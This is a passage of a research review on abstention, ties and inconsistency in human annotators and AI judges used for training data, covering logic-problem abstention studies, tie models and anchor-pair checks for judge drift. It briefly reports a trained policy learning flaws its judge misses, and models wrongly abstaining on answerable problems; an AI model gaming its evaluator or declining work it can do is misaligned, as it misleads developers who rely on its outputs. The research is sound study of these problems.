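Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether inconsistent ratings change the labels that developers would use. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the ratings by the variance expected from random groups of the same person's ratings, and they counted a high ratio as inconsistency. Annotators with low ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those with high ratios. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

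The simulation behind this figure repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. It produced 17 flips when drawing only from the consistent half of the annotators and 11 when drawing only from the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be 11 percent, and the published figure is close to the sum of the two counts. The 11 flips also suggest that some labels are fragile, because a prompt rated near 50 can switch between harmful and not harmful whenever the panel changes.

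A more serious weakness of the ratio is that prompts on one theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary. A person who scores every self-harm prompt near 100 gets a low ratio, while one who separates mild prompts from severe ones gets a higher ratio. Ratings near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, which could by itself make "consistent" annotators look stricter. An AI judge that scores nearly every prompt near the top would also get a low ratio for this reason.

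This weakens the paper's reply to its strongest critics, who say that better statistical models of noise could handle unreliable ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the noise is asymmetric because inconsistent annotators tend to call prompts harmless. If the ratio produces that pattern, the pattern is not evidence of such a tendency. Their other answer, that the four categories need different remedies, is more convincing, since more ratings will average out guesses but won't correct a misunderstood instruction.

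Annotators who pass attention checks still give inconsistent answers, and the inconsistency varies with the wording and type of content. Some researchers cite these findings in reply to the objection that annotators were just not paying attention. But attention checks catch only the worst cases, and satisficing theory itself predicts that effort will vary with the content.

Cost is a weaker objection. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add $250. They also accept that a person who prefers one response in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. This supports soft labels for constructed preferences but not for non-attitudes. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in developers' datasets, or whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve reward models.

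### When to offer a way out

Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to let annotators answer "unsure" or "cannot judge", not to penalize them for it, and to track how often they do. The survey experiments support this advice for poorly informed annotators but not for well-informed ones. By the 2024 estimates, the extra answers gained by forcing a choice are almost all real views when people are well informed, but mostly guesses when they are not.

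To apply this to training data, suppose annotators pick the better of two responses 75 percent of the time when they have a real view and half the time when they guess. The extra labels gained by requiring a choice would then be right 74 percent of the time for well-informed annotators and 57 percent for poorly informed ones. Labels from well-informed annotators are worth having at full weight, but the others are barely better than coin flips. A developer should offer a "no opinion" option mainly where annotators know little about the subject, and can reasonably require a choice where they know it well.

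People overstate their confidence when surveys ask them to choose an answer and then say how sure they are, although this format seems to offer both advantages and Elkjær and Wlezien recommend asking about confidence directly in online surveys. On the estate tax question, one group had to choose an answer, while the other could say "don't know", and 38.5 percent of them did. Of everyone who gave an answer, 79 percent said they were fairly or extremely sure. Even if every unsure answer came from the group that had to choose, only about a third of that group was unsure. Some people who would have said "don't know" must therefore have claimed to be sure of their forced answer.

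For AI judges, the survey experiments are more useful for their method than for the rates they found. Researchers had to compare different people, or ask the same people twice and hope that the first answer did not influence the second. An AI judge can compare the same pair with and without a "no opinion" option in separate calls that share no memory. If the judge is usually right when forced to choose on pairs it would otherwise decline, the option is discarding real judgments, but if it is right half the time, the option is removing guesses. Researchers have also added an "Unknown" answer to AI models' choices to test whether models use such an option for the same reasons as people.

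## Whether AI models abstain because they cannot tell

The closest AI counterpart to the survey experiments uses logic problems. Unlike opinion questions, these have known answers, so researchers can check whether a model that abstained could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models whether a conclusion was true or false given a list of facts. They then asked again with "Unknown" as a third answer, which was always wrong because every conclusion was either true or false.

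### Adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions

The 1,000 problems came in equal numbers from two datasets. FLD consists of machine-generated deductions that take up to 20 steps, and FOLIO has shorter arguments that people wrote in ordinary English.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Answered "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
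| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models abstained on 34.5 percent of the problems. A partner company hosted the models, and Ling and colleagues say that they performed very differently from the public versions, so the exact rates may not hold for the public versions.

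Replacing the label "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's response described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself causes the abstentions, whatever it means. However, the models were still instructed to decide whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", and the random word was the only label left for "undetermined". The test therefore shows that the choice of label hardly matters, but not that a meaningless third option would cause abstentions if the prompt never mentioned undetermined conclusions.

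The effect almost disappeared on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth answer lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose it on more than 7.4 percent of any question set. Relabelling the true-or-false answers as A, B and C made little difference, so the letter labels don't explain this. The models were told to select an option, with no suggestion that a question might have no answer, which may be part of the explanation. The tasks also differ, in that a failed search for a proof looks much like an undetermined conclusion, whereas a model can answer a multiple-choice question by picking the most plausible option.

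GPT-5.4-nano solved only about half of the multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning, yet it answered "Unknown" on just 5.6 percent of them. The same model abstained far too often on another kind of logic problem.

### What happened without the option

Ling and colleagues then made the models answer the true-or-false problems they had abstained on. The models got 66.1 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the models either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew 32 percent of the answers and guessed the other 68 percent. That 68 percent is close to the 73 percent that Elkjær and Wlezien estimated for people who know little about politics.

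The figure of 66.1 percent is probably too high, because the models got a hint and a second attempt. A follow-up message in the same conversation required them to choose, told them to pay more attention, and said that the problem "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". The main results allow a rough estimate without that help. If the option to abstain didn't affect accuracy on the problems the models still answered, the whole loss of 19.8 points came from the 34.5 percent on which they abstained. They would then have solved about 57 percent of those problems originally, which implies, allowing for lucky guesses, that they knew the answer to about 15 percent.

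A model can answer correctly without knowing the answer. In one FOLIO problem, the premises imply that Jack is human and say that he is either a human or a phone, so the conclusion that he is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". When it had to choose, it answered "False". Ling and colleagues treat its reasoning as having reached the right answer, but the model had shown only that the conclusion need not be true. A model that answers "False" whenever it can't find a proof will get every false conclusion right.

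The other example fits satisficing much better. The problem asked whether "Kendra is presidential" follows from a list of facts. Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano linked five facts into a complete proof. With the option, it abstained because no fact directly stated one of the steps it needed, although it could have derived that step from the given facts.

The abstentions were still informative. On 600 further problems where "Unknown" was the right answer, the models chose it 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.5 percent on the answerable ones. In an even mix of the two kinds, about 71 percent of the "Unknown" answers would be correct. The models also tended to abstain on harder problems. When they could abstain but chose to answer, they were right about 91 percent of the time, compared with 79.4 percent on all problems when they couldn't abstain. Their accuracy on the abstained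 problems is far below both figures, whether it is 57 or 66 percent.

The models' explanations did not help distinguish the two kinds of abstention. When Ling and colleagues asked whether each problem had been too difficult or was objectively unanswerable, the models called it unanswerable at least 94.6 percent of the time. Repeating the question didn't help much, since the models answered "Unknown" in all three repeats on 66 percent of these problems. A developer who asks a judge why it called a tie, or checks whether it does so again, could be misled in the same way.

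### Difficulty, training and size

Models abstained more on FLD problems that needed more steps, with a correlation of 0.32. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because abstention rates could exceed 20 percent even on problems that needed only one to three steps.

Ling and colleagues attribute much of the rest to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a language model to follow requests. They compared Gemma 4 models of four sizes before and after it. In the two smallest, tuning raised both accuracy and false abstentions. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. In the two largest, tuning still raised accuracy, but the difference in abstention nearly vanished, because larger tuned models abstained less than smaller ones and larger untuned models abstained more.

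They propose that this happens because training rewards an abstention the same way whether the question was impossible or just hard. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training data.

They also argue that the models work out the right answer and then override it in their last layers. As evidence, they measured how strongly each layer of a small open model, Olmo-3-7B, favored "Unknown". Offering "Unknown" as an option raised this preference sharply in the last eight layers, especially in the instruction-tuned version. Some of that rise is unsurprising, because the prompt without the option gave the model no reason to produce the word.

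The written reasoning is weak evidence that models reach an answer and then override it by choosing "Unknown". When an automatic classifier found a conclusion in the reasoning behind an abstention, that conclusion was right only 52 percent of the time, no better than chance. The figure for the same problems was 58 percent in the original runs without "Unknown". It seems more likely that the option often makes a model stop before it has worked out an answer.

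### Models that answer when they should abstain

Other experiments find too little abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, but never mentions the dog's weight. Most of the questions had no "Unknown" option, so models usually had to point out the problem themselves. Depending on the dataset, they did so on anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the unanswerable questions.

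Larger models did hardly any better. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention by an average of 24 percent, and the models often gave definite answers even when their reasoning expressed doubt. Abstention fell similarly after reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Such a reward favors guessing over abstaining, because a guess is sometimes right. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention but did not solve the problem. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

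An explicit option doesn't always fix this. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person or thing, such as someone's nationality. The two values were equally plausible and the tables named no sources, so the models had no basis for choosing. The possible answers were the two values and "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave "Can't be answered" a probability below 10 percent, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than half. Naming a source for each value changed this only slightly for most models.

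Models also seem reluctant to declare a tie when choosing between people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a transplant. People often expressed indecision, but the models rarely did, even when they could choose to flip a coin. Fine-tuning on a few examples often brought the models closer to the human pattern, so their reluctance is probably not a fixed limit on their abilities.

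### How wording and task produce both failures

Whether a model abstains too much or too little depends on whether the prompt suggests abstaining and on what the model would have to do if it didn't abstain. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) varied both factors in tests of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b.

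Some questions gave the models a partial list of someone's preferences. If the person prefers A to B and B to C, it follows that they prefer A to C, but the list doesn't show how they rank an unrelated item D. When the models answered freely, they did much worse on questions that had no determinate answer than on those that did. Offering the choice "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini recognize pairs that the list didn't rank, but it made Claude abstain on pairs that the list did rank.

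The researchers also asked the models to match two groups of people so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. When people are indifferent between some partners, strict versions of this requirement may be impossible to meet. When the models had to construct a matching and could report that none existed, they did so too often. When they chose from a list of proposed matchings, they never picked "none of the above" if a valid matching was present, and picked it too rarely if none was. Nearly all their wrong choices met a weaker version of the requirement.

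Constructing a matching takes a long search, which a model can end by reporting that no matching exists. When a model chooses from a list, some option always looks nearly right. Comparing two responses is more like choosing from a list, which suggests that a judge will tend to name a winner unless its instructions encourage ties.

Another of their tests is even closer to judging. Suppose a person ranks four items, and one bundle has the first and fourth while another has the second and third. The ranking doesn't determine which bundle the person would prefer. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had 20, usually without mentioning that they were assuming a rule. A judge might do the same when one response is more accurate and the other is clearer, and pick a winner by a criterion nobody gave it.

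### Judges with a tie option

AI judges can be reluctant to call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge about 5,100 pairs of answers from chatbots that search the web. Human users had called 20.5 percent of the pairs ties and rated both answers bad in another 11.4 percent. GPT-4.1 called only 4.25 percent ties.

Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which reserved ties for responses that cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, and which offered no "both bad" option. GPT-4.1 declared few ties, but it did so more often when the user had not picked a winner. The published counts imply that it tied on about 9 percent of those pairs and about 2 percent of the others. It still named a winner on most of the pairs that users had not ranked.

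In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, with and without the option to answer "Equal". Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The article was placed either before or after the summaries, giving eight combinations of judge and layout.

The share of "Equal" verdicts on the same pairs ranged from 0 to 26 percent, depending on the judge and layout. Pairs that a judge called equal in both orders were somewhat more similar in content than pairs on which it always named a winner, so these ties were not random. Pairs on which forced choices reversed were hardly more similar than the rest. A declared tie therefore seems to be better evidence than a reversal that two responses are similar.

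Offering "Equal" did not reliably make the judges more consistent. With the article first, GPT-5-mini picked opposite winners when the summaries were swapped on 27.1 percent of pairs if it had to choose. With the option, that fell to 12.8 percent, but on another 26.4 percent it called the pair equal in one order and named a winner in the other. The share of pairs on which it named the same winner in both orders fell from 72.9 to 48.2 percent, so adding the option removed a stable preference on about a quarter of the pairs. Nobody labelled the better summary, so we don't know how many of those preferences were right.

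Adding a tie option can change a judge's other verdicts even if the judge rarely chooses it. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "Equal", yet with the article first, the share of pairs on which it reversed its choice rose from 53.2 to 69.8 percent when the option was added.

Zarei and colleagues got the most consistent verdicts when the judges also wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing the two on separate criteria. But the judges called 51 to 67 percent of the comparisons equal in both presentation orders and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9 to 29 percent. With the same analysis but no "Equal" option, they picked the same winner in 37 to 73 percent. Much of the added consistency therefore came from repeated ties.

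*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Ling's test of whether a model could have answered. The judges could always call a tie, but their instructions varied in how strictly they had to ignore citations and similar features. In 100 pairs, both responses gave the same correct answer, but the one with citations left out a step in its supporting argument. Two human annotators independently preferred the complete response in 91 of these pairs.

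With the mildest instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the complete response every time. With the strictest, it did so 2 percent of the time and called nearly all the other pairs ties. The judges still picked the correct answer at least 93 percent of the time when the other was wrong. An instruction to put correctness first, which is much closer to what a developer might write, made Claude Sonnet 4.6 call a tie in 28.5 percent of comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 21 percent.

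The judges may have seen the difference and still called these pairs ties. If correctness comes first and both final answers are correct, a tie is a reasonable reading of the instruction. When Zhao and colleagues first had the judge rewrite each response without citations and record any missing support, the commercial judges again chose the complete response at least 97 percent of the time. That step does part of the judging, so the results aren't entirely comparable. Ties were appropriate on another 100 pairs, which differed only in how specific the responses were. Both the human annotators and the judges called most of those pairs ties.

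Ties from separate scores may be even weaker evidence of what a judge can tell apart. In direct comparisons, GPT-5 agreed with the reference labels on about 81 percent of all pairs, according to Landesberg, and did almost as well on the pairs that its separate scores had tied. The tied pairs were therefore hardly more difficult for it than the rest, unlike the logic problems on which models chose "Unknown".

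There is less evidence on abstentions in grading. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians followed an instruction to abstain when they lacked the expertise to grade an answer, and they abstained more as the questions got harder. The AI graders did not do so consistently. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes an evaluator that gave "not applicable" a higher probability when more human annotators had chosen it, with a correlation of 0.62 across only 25 dialogues.

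### How far the comparison with survey respondents holds

Difficulty affects AI models much as it affects people. People say "don't know" more often about obscure policies, and the models in Ling's study answered "Unknown" more often when a proof took more steps. The effect of ability, which in models corresponds to size and training, is less consistent. Smaller instruction-tuned Gemma models abstained more than larger ones, but size made almost no difference in *AbstentionBench*. In the test with conflicting tables, most of the models that almost never abstained were small.

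Motivation and fatigue have no clear counterpart in AI judges. People in the 2002 experiments chose "no opinion" more often late in an interview, but a judge that handles each pair in a separate call doesn't tire, because nothing carries over from earlier pairs. A small judge can become lenient when it grades many criteria in one call, but the likely cause is the size of the task. Developers can set how much reasoning a model does, but this limit doesn't give the model a motive to save effort. If a judge stops too early when it has a tie option, the cause is its training and prompt, so remedies for bored respondents, such as shorter interviews, may not apply.

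AI models also react to wording in ways that people don't. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) repeated classic survey experiments on language models, and no model showed the human pattern on all of them. Every model also changed its answers significantly after edits that don't affect people. One human pattern is that people without a view split between a neutral midpoint and "don't know" when a survey offers both. So a developer who gives a judge separate "equal" and "cannot judge" options can't assume that it will use them as people do or keep their meanings distinct.

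Some answers may reflect only the layout of the question. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models questions from a US census survey and found that the order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. Once they randomized the order, the answers were spread almost evenly across the options. Current models are much more capable, but the judges that compared summaries still tended to favor whichever summary was next to the article. An even split among people can mean that many have no opinion, but from a judge it can also mean that randomizing the order has averaged out a strong position bias.

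## How to tell closer responses from a weaker judge

Suppose a judge calls 30 percent of pairs ties early in training and 47 percent a month later. The responses may have become closer in quality, or the judge may have become more cautious or worse at detecting differences. The developer can't distinguish these causes from the tie rate alone and needs other measurements, mostly on pairs with a known quality gap.

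### Three causes of the same rise

In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie simplifies to

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{\cosh(d/2) + \nu}$$

Here d is the gap the judge perceives between the two responses, and ν is the tie parameter. Ties become rarer as the perceived gap widens, because the hyperbolic cosine, cosh, equals 1 at zero and grows in both directions. The better response wins a share σ(d) of the decisive verdicts.

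At a gap of 3 with ν = 1, the judge ties on 30 percent of pairs, and 95 percent of its decisive verdicts favour the better response. Three different changes each raise the tie rate to 47 percent:

- **Closer responses:** the true gap narrows to 1. Only 73 percent of decisive verdicts now favour the better response.
- **A more cautious judge:** ν rises to 2.09. The share stays at 95 percent.
- **A less sensitive judge:** sensitivity falls to a third, so the judge perceives a gap of 3 as a gap of 1. The share is again 73 percent.

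Human labels for the training pairs would identify the cautious judge, because its decisive verdicts are as accurate as before. But the labels would not show whether the responses are closer or the judge is less sensitive. The verdicts depend only on the true gap between the responses multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, and that product is 1 in both cases.

### What anchor pairs add

The true gap between the responses in an anchor pair stays the same, so any change in the verdicts on these pairs must come from the judge. A developer can estimate the gaps from human votes. For example, if 95 percent of annotators prefer one response, the gap is about 3. The table assumes that every anchor pair has a gap of 3.

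| Cause | Ties on training pairs | Decisive verdicts right | Ties on anchors | Decisive verdicts right on anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 30% | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| Closer responses | 47% | 73% | 30% | 95% |
| More cautious judge | 47% | 95% | 47% | 95% |
| Less sensitive judge | 47% | 73% | 47% | 73% |

Under the Rao-Kupper model, caution would instead make the decisive verdicts more accurate. Under either model, if the judge declares more ties on the anchors, steady or rising accuracy in its decisive verdicts suggests that it has become more cautious, and falling accuracy suggests that it has lost sensitivity.

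Anchors can also reveal a failure that barely changes the tie rate. For example, a Rao-Kupper judge might tie on 30 percent of pairs with a gap of 3 and be right on 99 percent of the rest. If its perceptual errors triple in size, its tie rate falls to 28 percent, but its accuracy on the pairs it decides drops to 79 percent.

It helps to include some anchors of equal quality. Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can perceive something from how readily the observer reports it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models decide to act, gives the standard measure of sensitivity:

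$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

Sensitivity, d′, is z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of unequal pairs on which a judge names a winner, FA is the same share for equal pairs, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the Davidson example, the original judge names a winner on 70 percent of unequal pairs and 50 percent of equal ones, so d′ is 0.53. The cautious judge names a winner on 53 and 32 percent, which also gives 0.53. The less sensitive judge names a winner on 53 and 50 percent, which gives 0.08.

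The set of unequal anchors has to be large enough to show a real change in the tie rate. With 200 anchors, a rise from 30 to 47 percent is about 3.5 standard errors, but with 50 it is under 2 and could be chance. Anchors that are too close in quality are little use, however many there are. At a gap of 0.5, the judge's tie rate would rise by less than 1 percentage point even if the judge lost two thirds of its sensitivity.

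The developer also needs to know how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) finds that even judges fixed to one version change some verdicts between runs, and that the share of items with any such change differs about 40-fold between judges. More runs can raise that share but not lower it, so the baseline and later checks should use the same number of runs.

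### Caution and sensitivity in real judges

Real judges don't always fit one row of the table. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* compared a neutral instruction with a stricter one on 102 pairs with a labelled better response, each judged in both orders. Two of the judges reacted differently:

| Judge | Instruction | Right | Tie | Wrong | Decisive verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 83% |
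| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 88% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 85% |

Qwen2.5-32B behaved like a more cautious Rao-Kupper judge, and Qwen3.6-35B behaved more like one that had lost sensitivity. But both changes in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, and the paper warns that such counts do not show whether a judge became more cautious or less sensitive.

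A cautious judge can also miss real differences. In a smaller test with constructed answers, the strict instruction stopped Qwen2.5-32B from naming a winner when both answers met the same requirements. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the share of correct verdicts fell from 94 to 50 percent because the judge called ties instead.

An average over all anchors can hide poor performance on one type of task. In a larger test of another Qwen judge under the strict instruction, the judge picked the labelled response in 80 percent of comparisons overall but in only 38 percent of those about following precise instructions. Developers should therefore report anchor results separately for each type of task.

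### When the judge's version changes

A judge hosted by another company may change during training without notice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* points out that accuracy alone cannot explain a shift in results after such a change. The new version may be more capable, have different biases or fail on different tasks, or the software may read its output differently. A newer version is also not reliably better. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 46 to 62 percent between the two smallest Qwen3 judges, but successive releases of the MiniMax judge differed by at most 2.2 points, with no statistically significant differences.

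In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score machine-learning research proposals. Two of the new versions separated sound anchor proposals from flawed ones better than the old ones did. The third, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, which tied 86 percent of pairs. Fifty-nine percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed.

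The new Mistral could still tell proposals apart. It wrote a specific justification for each one, and when it listed defects without giving a score, its defect counts separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's did. The problem arose when it converted its assessment into a number. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the same judge still discriminated well when it scored code reviews. A developer who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the judge had become less sensitive to differences.

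Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version of a judge with about 200 calls on 48 anchors before using it. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the developer should withhold the new version. If the scores still vary but their order has changed, the developer should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If all the scores have moved up or down together, recalibration is enough. Recalibration cannot repair a collapse, because any formula applied to the scores gives equal scores equal results.

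The evidence for this procedure is limited. Zhang and Yang set the cutoffs after seeing some of the data, although they then gave sensible diagnoses for two more pairs of commercial models. Anchors can also exaggerate a change. The new Gemma judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only by 0.11 on the other proposals, which could be chance.

Repeatedly checking whether a judge has changed makes false alarms more likely, because each check is another chance to be wrong. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied companies that use a judge to monitor a product and need to know whether a falling score means a worse product or a changed judge. A common method compares the judge with human labels after every new observation, using a test with a 5 percent error rate. On data where nothing had changed, this method raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs.

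Li's alternative has the judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items, and works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If it has not changed, the bets are fair, so a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often it is checked. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A developer could apply the same method to the tie rate of anchor pairs, though Li tested it only on scores.

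### Old anchors cannot reveal new tricks

If the judge's results on the anchors stay the same, the judge has not changed, but the responses have not necessarily become closer. The policy may have learned to produce flaws that the judge misses, as it did in Zhou's experiment. Anchors collected before training would not have revealed that problem, because neither the anchors nor the judge had changed.

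To catch this, the developer needs new test pairs made from the policy's current responses. The developer can pair a correct response with a wrong one on problems with checkable answers, and a good response with a deliberately flawed copy on other tasks. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues for a test of this kind, in which a small edit changes what the judge should measure and a valid judge must change its verdict. For example, changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins" makes the claim much stronger. A judge can miss such a change even if its verdicts are stable and it shows no known bias.

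The flawed version should not be identifiable by its length or style. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* cites a set of test items on which a rule based only on length matched the labels better than the judge did. Added flaws may also be easier to spot than the ones a policy learns to hide, so doing well on edited pairs is weaker evidence of a judge's ability than doing well on the policy's own mistakes.

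### What forced choices leave open

Some developers see no ties because their judge must always choose. Its verdicts have the same ambiguity in another form. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved which facts about a pair each way of asking can reveal. They describe the answers with three numbers:

- The average preference, μ, is the share of answers that favour A minus the share that favour B.
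- The non-binary share, n, is the share that favour neither, whether because of a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare.
- Stable disagreement, τ, is the variance between annotators in their own average preferences.

If annotators without a preference flip a fair coin when they have to choose, A wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. Forced choices therefore reveal μ. They leave the other two numbers open within wide limits:

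$$n \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - n - \mu^2$$

Suppose A wins 70 percent of forced choices, so μ is 0.4. Perhaps 70 percent of annotators always prefer A and 30 percent always prefer B, or perhaps 40 percent prefer A and the other 60 percent have no preference and split evenly. Asking more annotators to choose once each cannot distinguish these two cases.

Two other ways of asking supply the missing numbers. The table shows how they separate three explanations of an even split:

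| Explanation | A wins when annotators must choose | Same annotator repeats the choice | Annotators answer "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer can measure n directly by allowing abstentions, and can estimate τ by repeating questions. The rate at which two annotators disagree with each other is exactly τ/2 higher than the rate at which one annotator gives different answers to the same question. The developer can average this difference over many response pairs, so each pair needs only two annotators and one repeated question. The annotators can also be different AI judges.

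Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, and AI judges may not meet its assumptions. A judge without a preference may always pick the first response, although randomly ordering the responses makes that choice equivalent to a fair coin flip. More seriously, the proof assumes that the extra option doesn't change the underlying preferences, but Zarei and colleagues found that adding "Equal" removed some stable preferences. The method also puts ties and refusals in one category, so it can measure how many answers favour neither response but not why.

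### Forcing a choice on tied pairs

The developer can check whether a judge had a preference it did not report by resubmitting its tied pairs in new conversations, in both orders and without a tie option. This is most informative on anchors, where the developer knows the right answer. If the judge is usually right, it was calling ties on pairs it could tell apart rather than on pairs where it would have been guessing, and the developer should change the instruction about ties.

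Most results fall between guessing and full accuracy, like the 66 percent that Ling and colleagues found on logic problems. With 200 tied anchors, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a developer could easily tell 66 percent from guessing, but not 55 percent.

On ordinary training pairs, the developer can check only whether the judge picks the same winner when the order of the responses is swapped. A consistent choice may still reflect a bias, and if the choice changes, the developer can't tell whether the responses are equally good or too hard for the judge to compare. Asking the judge to explain helps little, since Ling's models nearly always attributed the problem to the question.

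### Identical pairs

Food researchers check whether people report preferences they cannot have by offering them two samples of the same product. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran such tests with more than 2,000 consumers. When people compared identical potato chips and could answer "no preference", only about 30 percent did. Offering two or three versions of that answer raised the share to as much as 60 percent. In Davidson's model, this change in the answer options alone raised ν from 0.43 to 1.5.

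Results on identical samples provide a baseline for real comparisons. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) gave consumers real pairs and identical "placebo" pairs of chips, orange juices and cookies. The placebo pairs show how many preferences the test itself produces, and any difference from that baseline on the real pairs is better evidence of a real preference. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) also used placebo pairs to find people who avoid answering "no preference", so that researchers could exclude them.

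The baseline has to be precise. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) found in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that one proposed test produced too many false positives unless the baseline came from a very large sample. A developer who estimates a judge's normal tie rate from a few dozen pairs could have the same problem.

AI judges do much better on identical pairs than people do, probably because they can detect that the texts match. In the 102-pair test from *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, neither Qwen judge named a winner between identical responses under either instruction. But a judge that called everything a tie would get the same result, and under the strict instruction, Qwen2.5-32B picked the better response in only 59 percent of real comparisons.

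Pairs with different wording but equal quality are a harder test than identical pairs, and can reveal position bias that identical pairs miss. The small model Llama-3.1-8B tied on all 40 pairs of identical texts. On 60 pairs of different answers that met the same requirements, it always named a winner, and in 58 of them it picked the response in the same position in both orders.

Programs make good equal pairs because software can verify that they are equivalent. In another test from the same paper, three judges compared 96 correct programs with differently written equivalents and with faulty versions. All three judges called every equivalent pair a tie, in both orders. Qwen3.8 picked the correct program over the faulty one in at least 95 percent of comparisons, and gpt-oss-120b always did. The programs were simple, but the test shows that a judge can recognize equality and still detect real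 differences.

### A second judge and human audits

A second judge can reveal differences that the first one missed. If it picks the same winner in both presentation orders on many pairs that the first judge tied, a person should check a sample of them, because the second judge may have found a real flaw or may just prefer longer responses. If the second judge also ties, the responses may be equally good, or both judges may have missed the same difference.

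Adding votes from the same judge helps very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, errors on repeated calls to Qwen3 judges had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as one independent vote. Panels of different models also improved less than they would have if their errors had been independent. A second judge is most useful if it has something the first one lacks, such as a reference answer or the ability to solve the problem.

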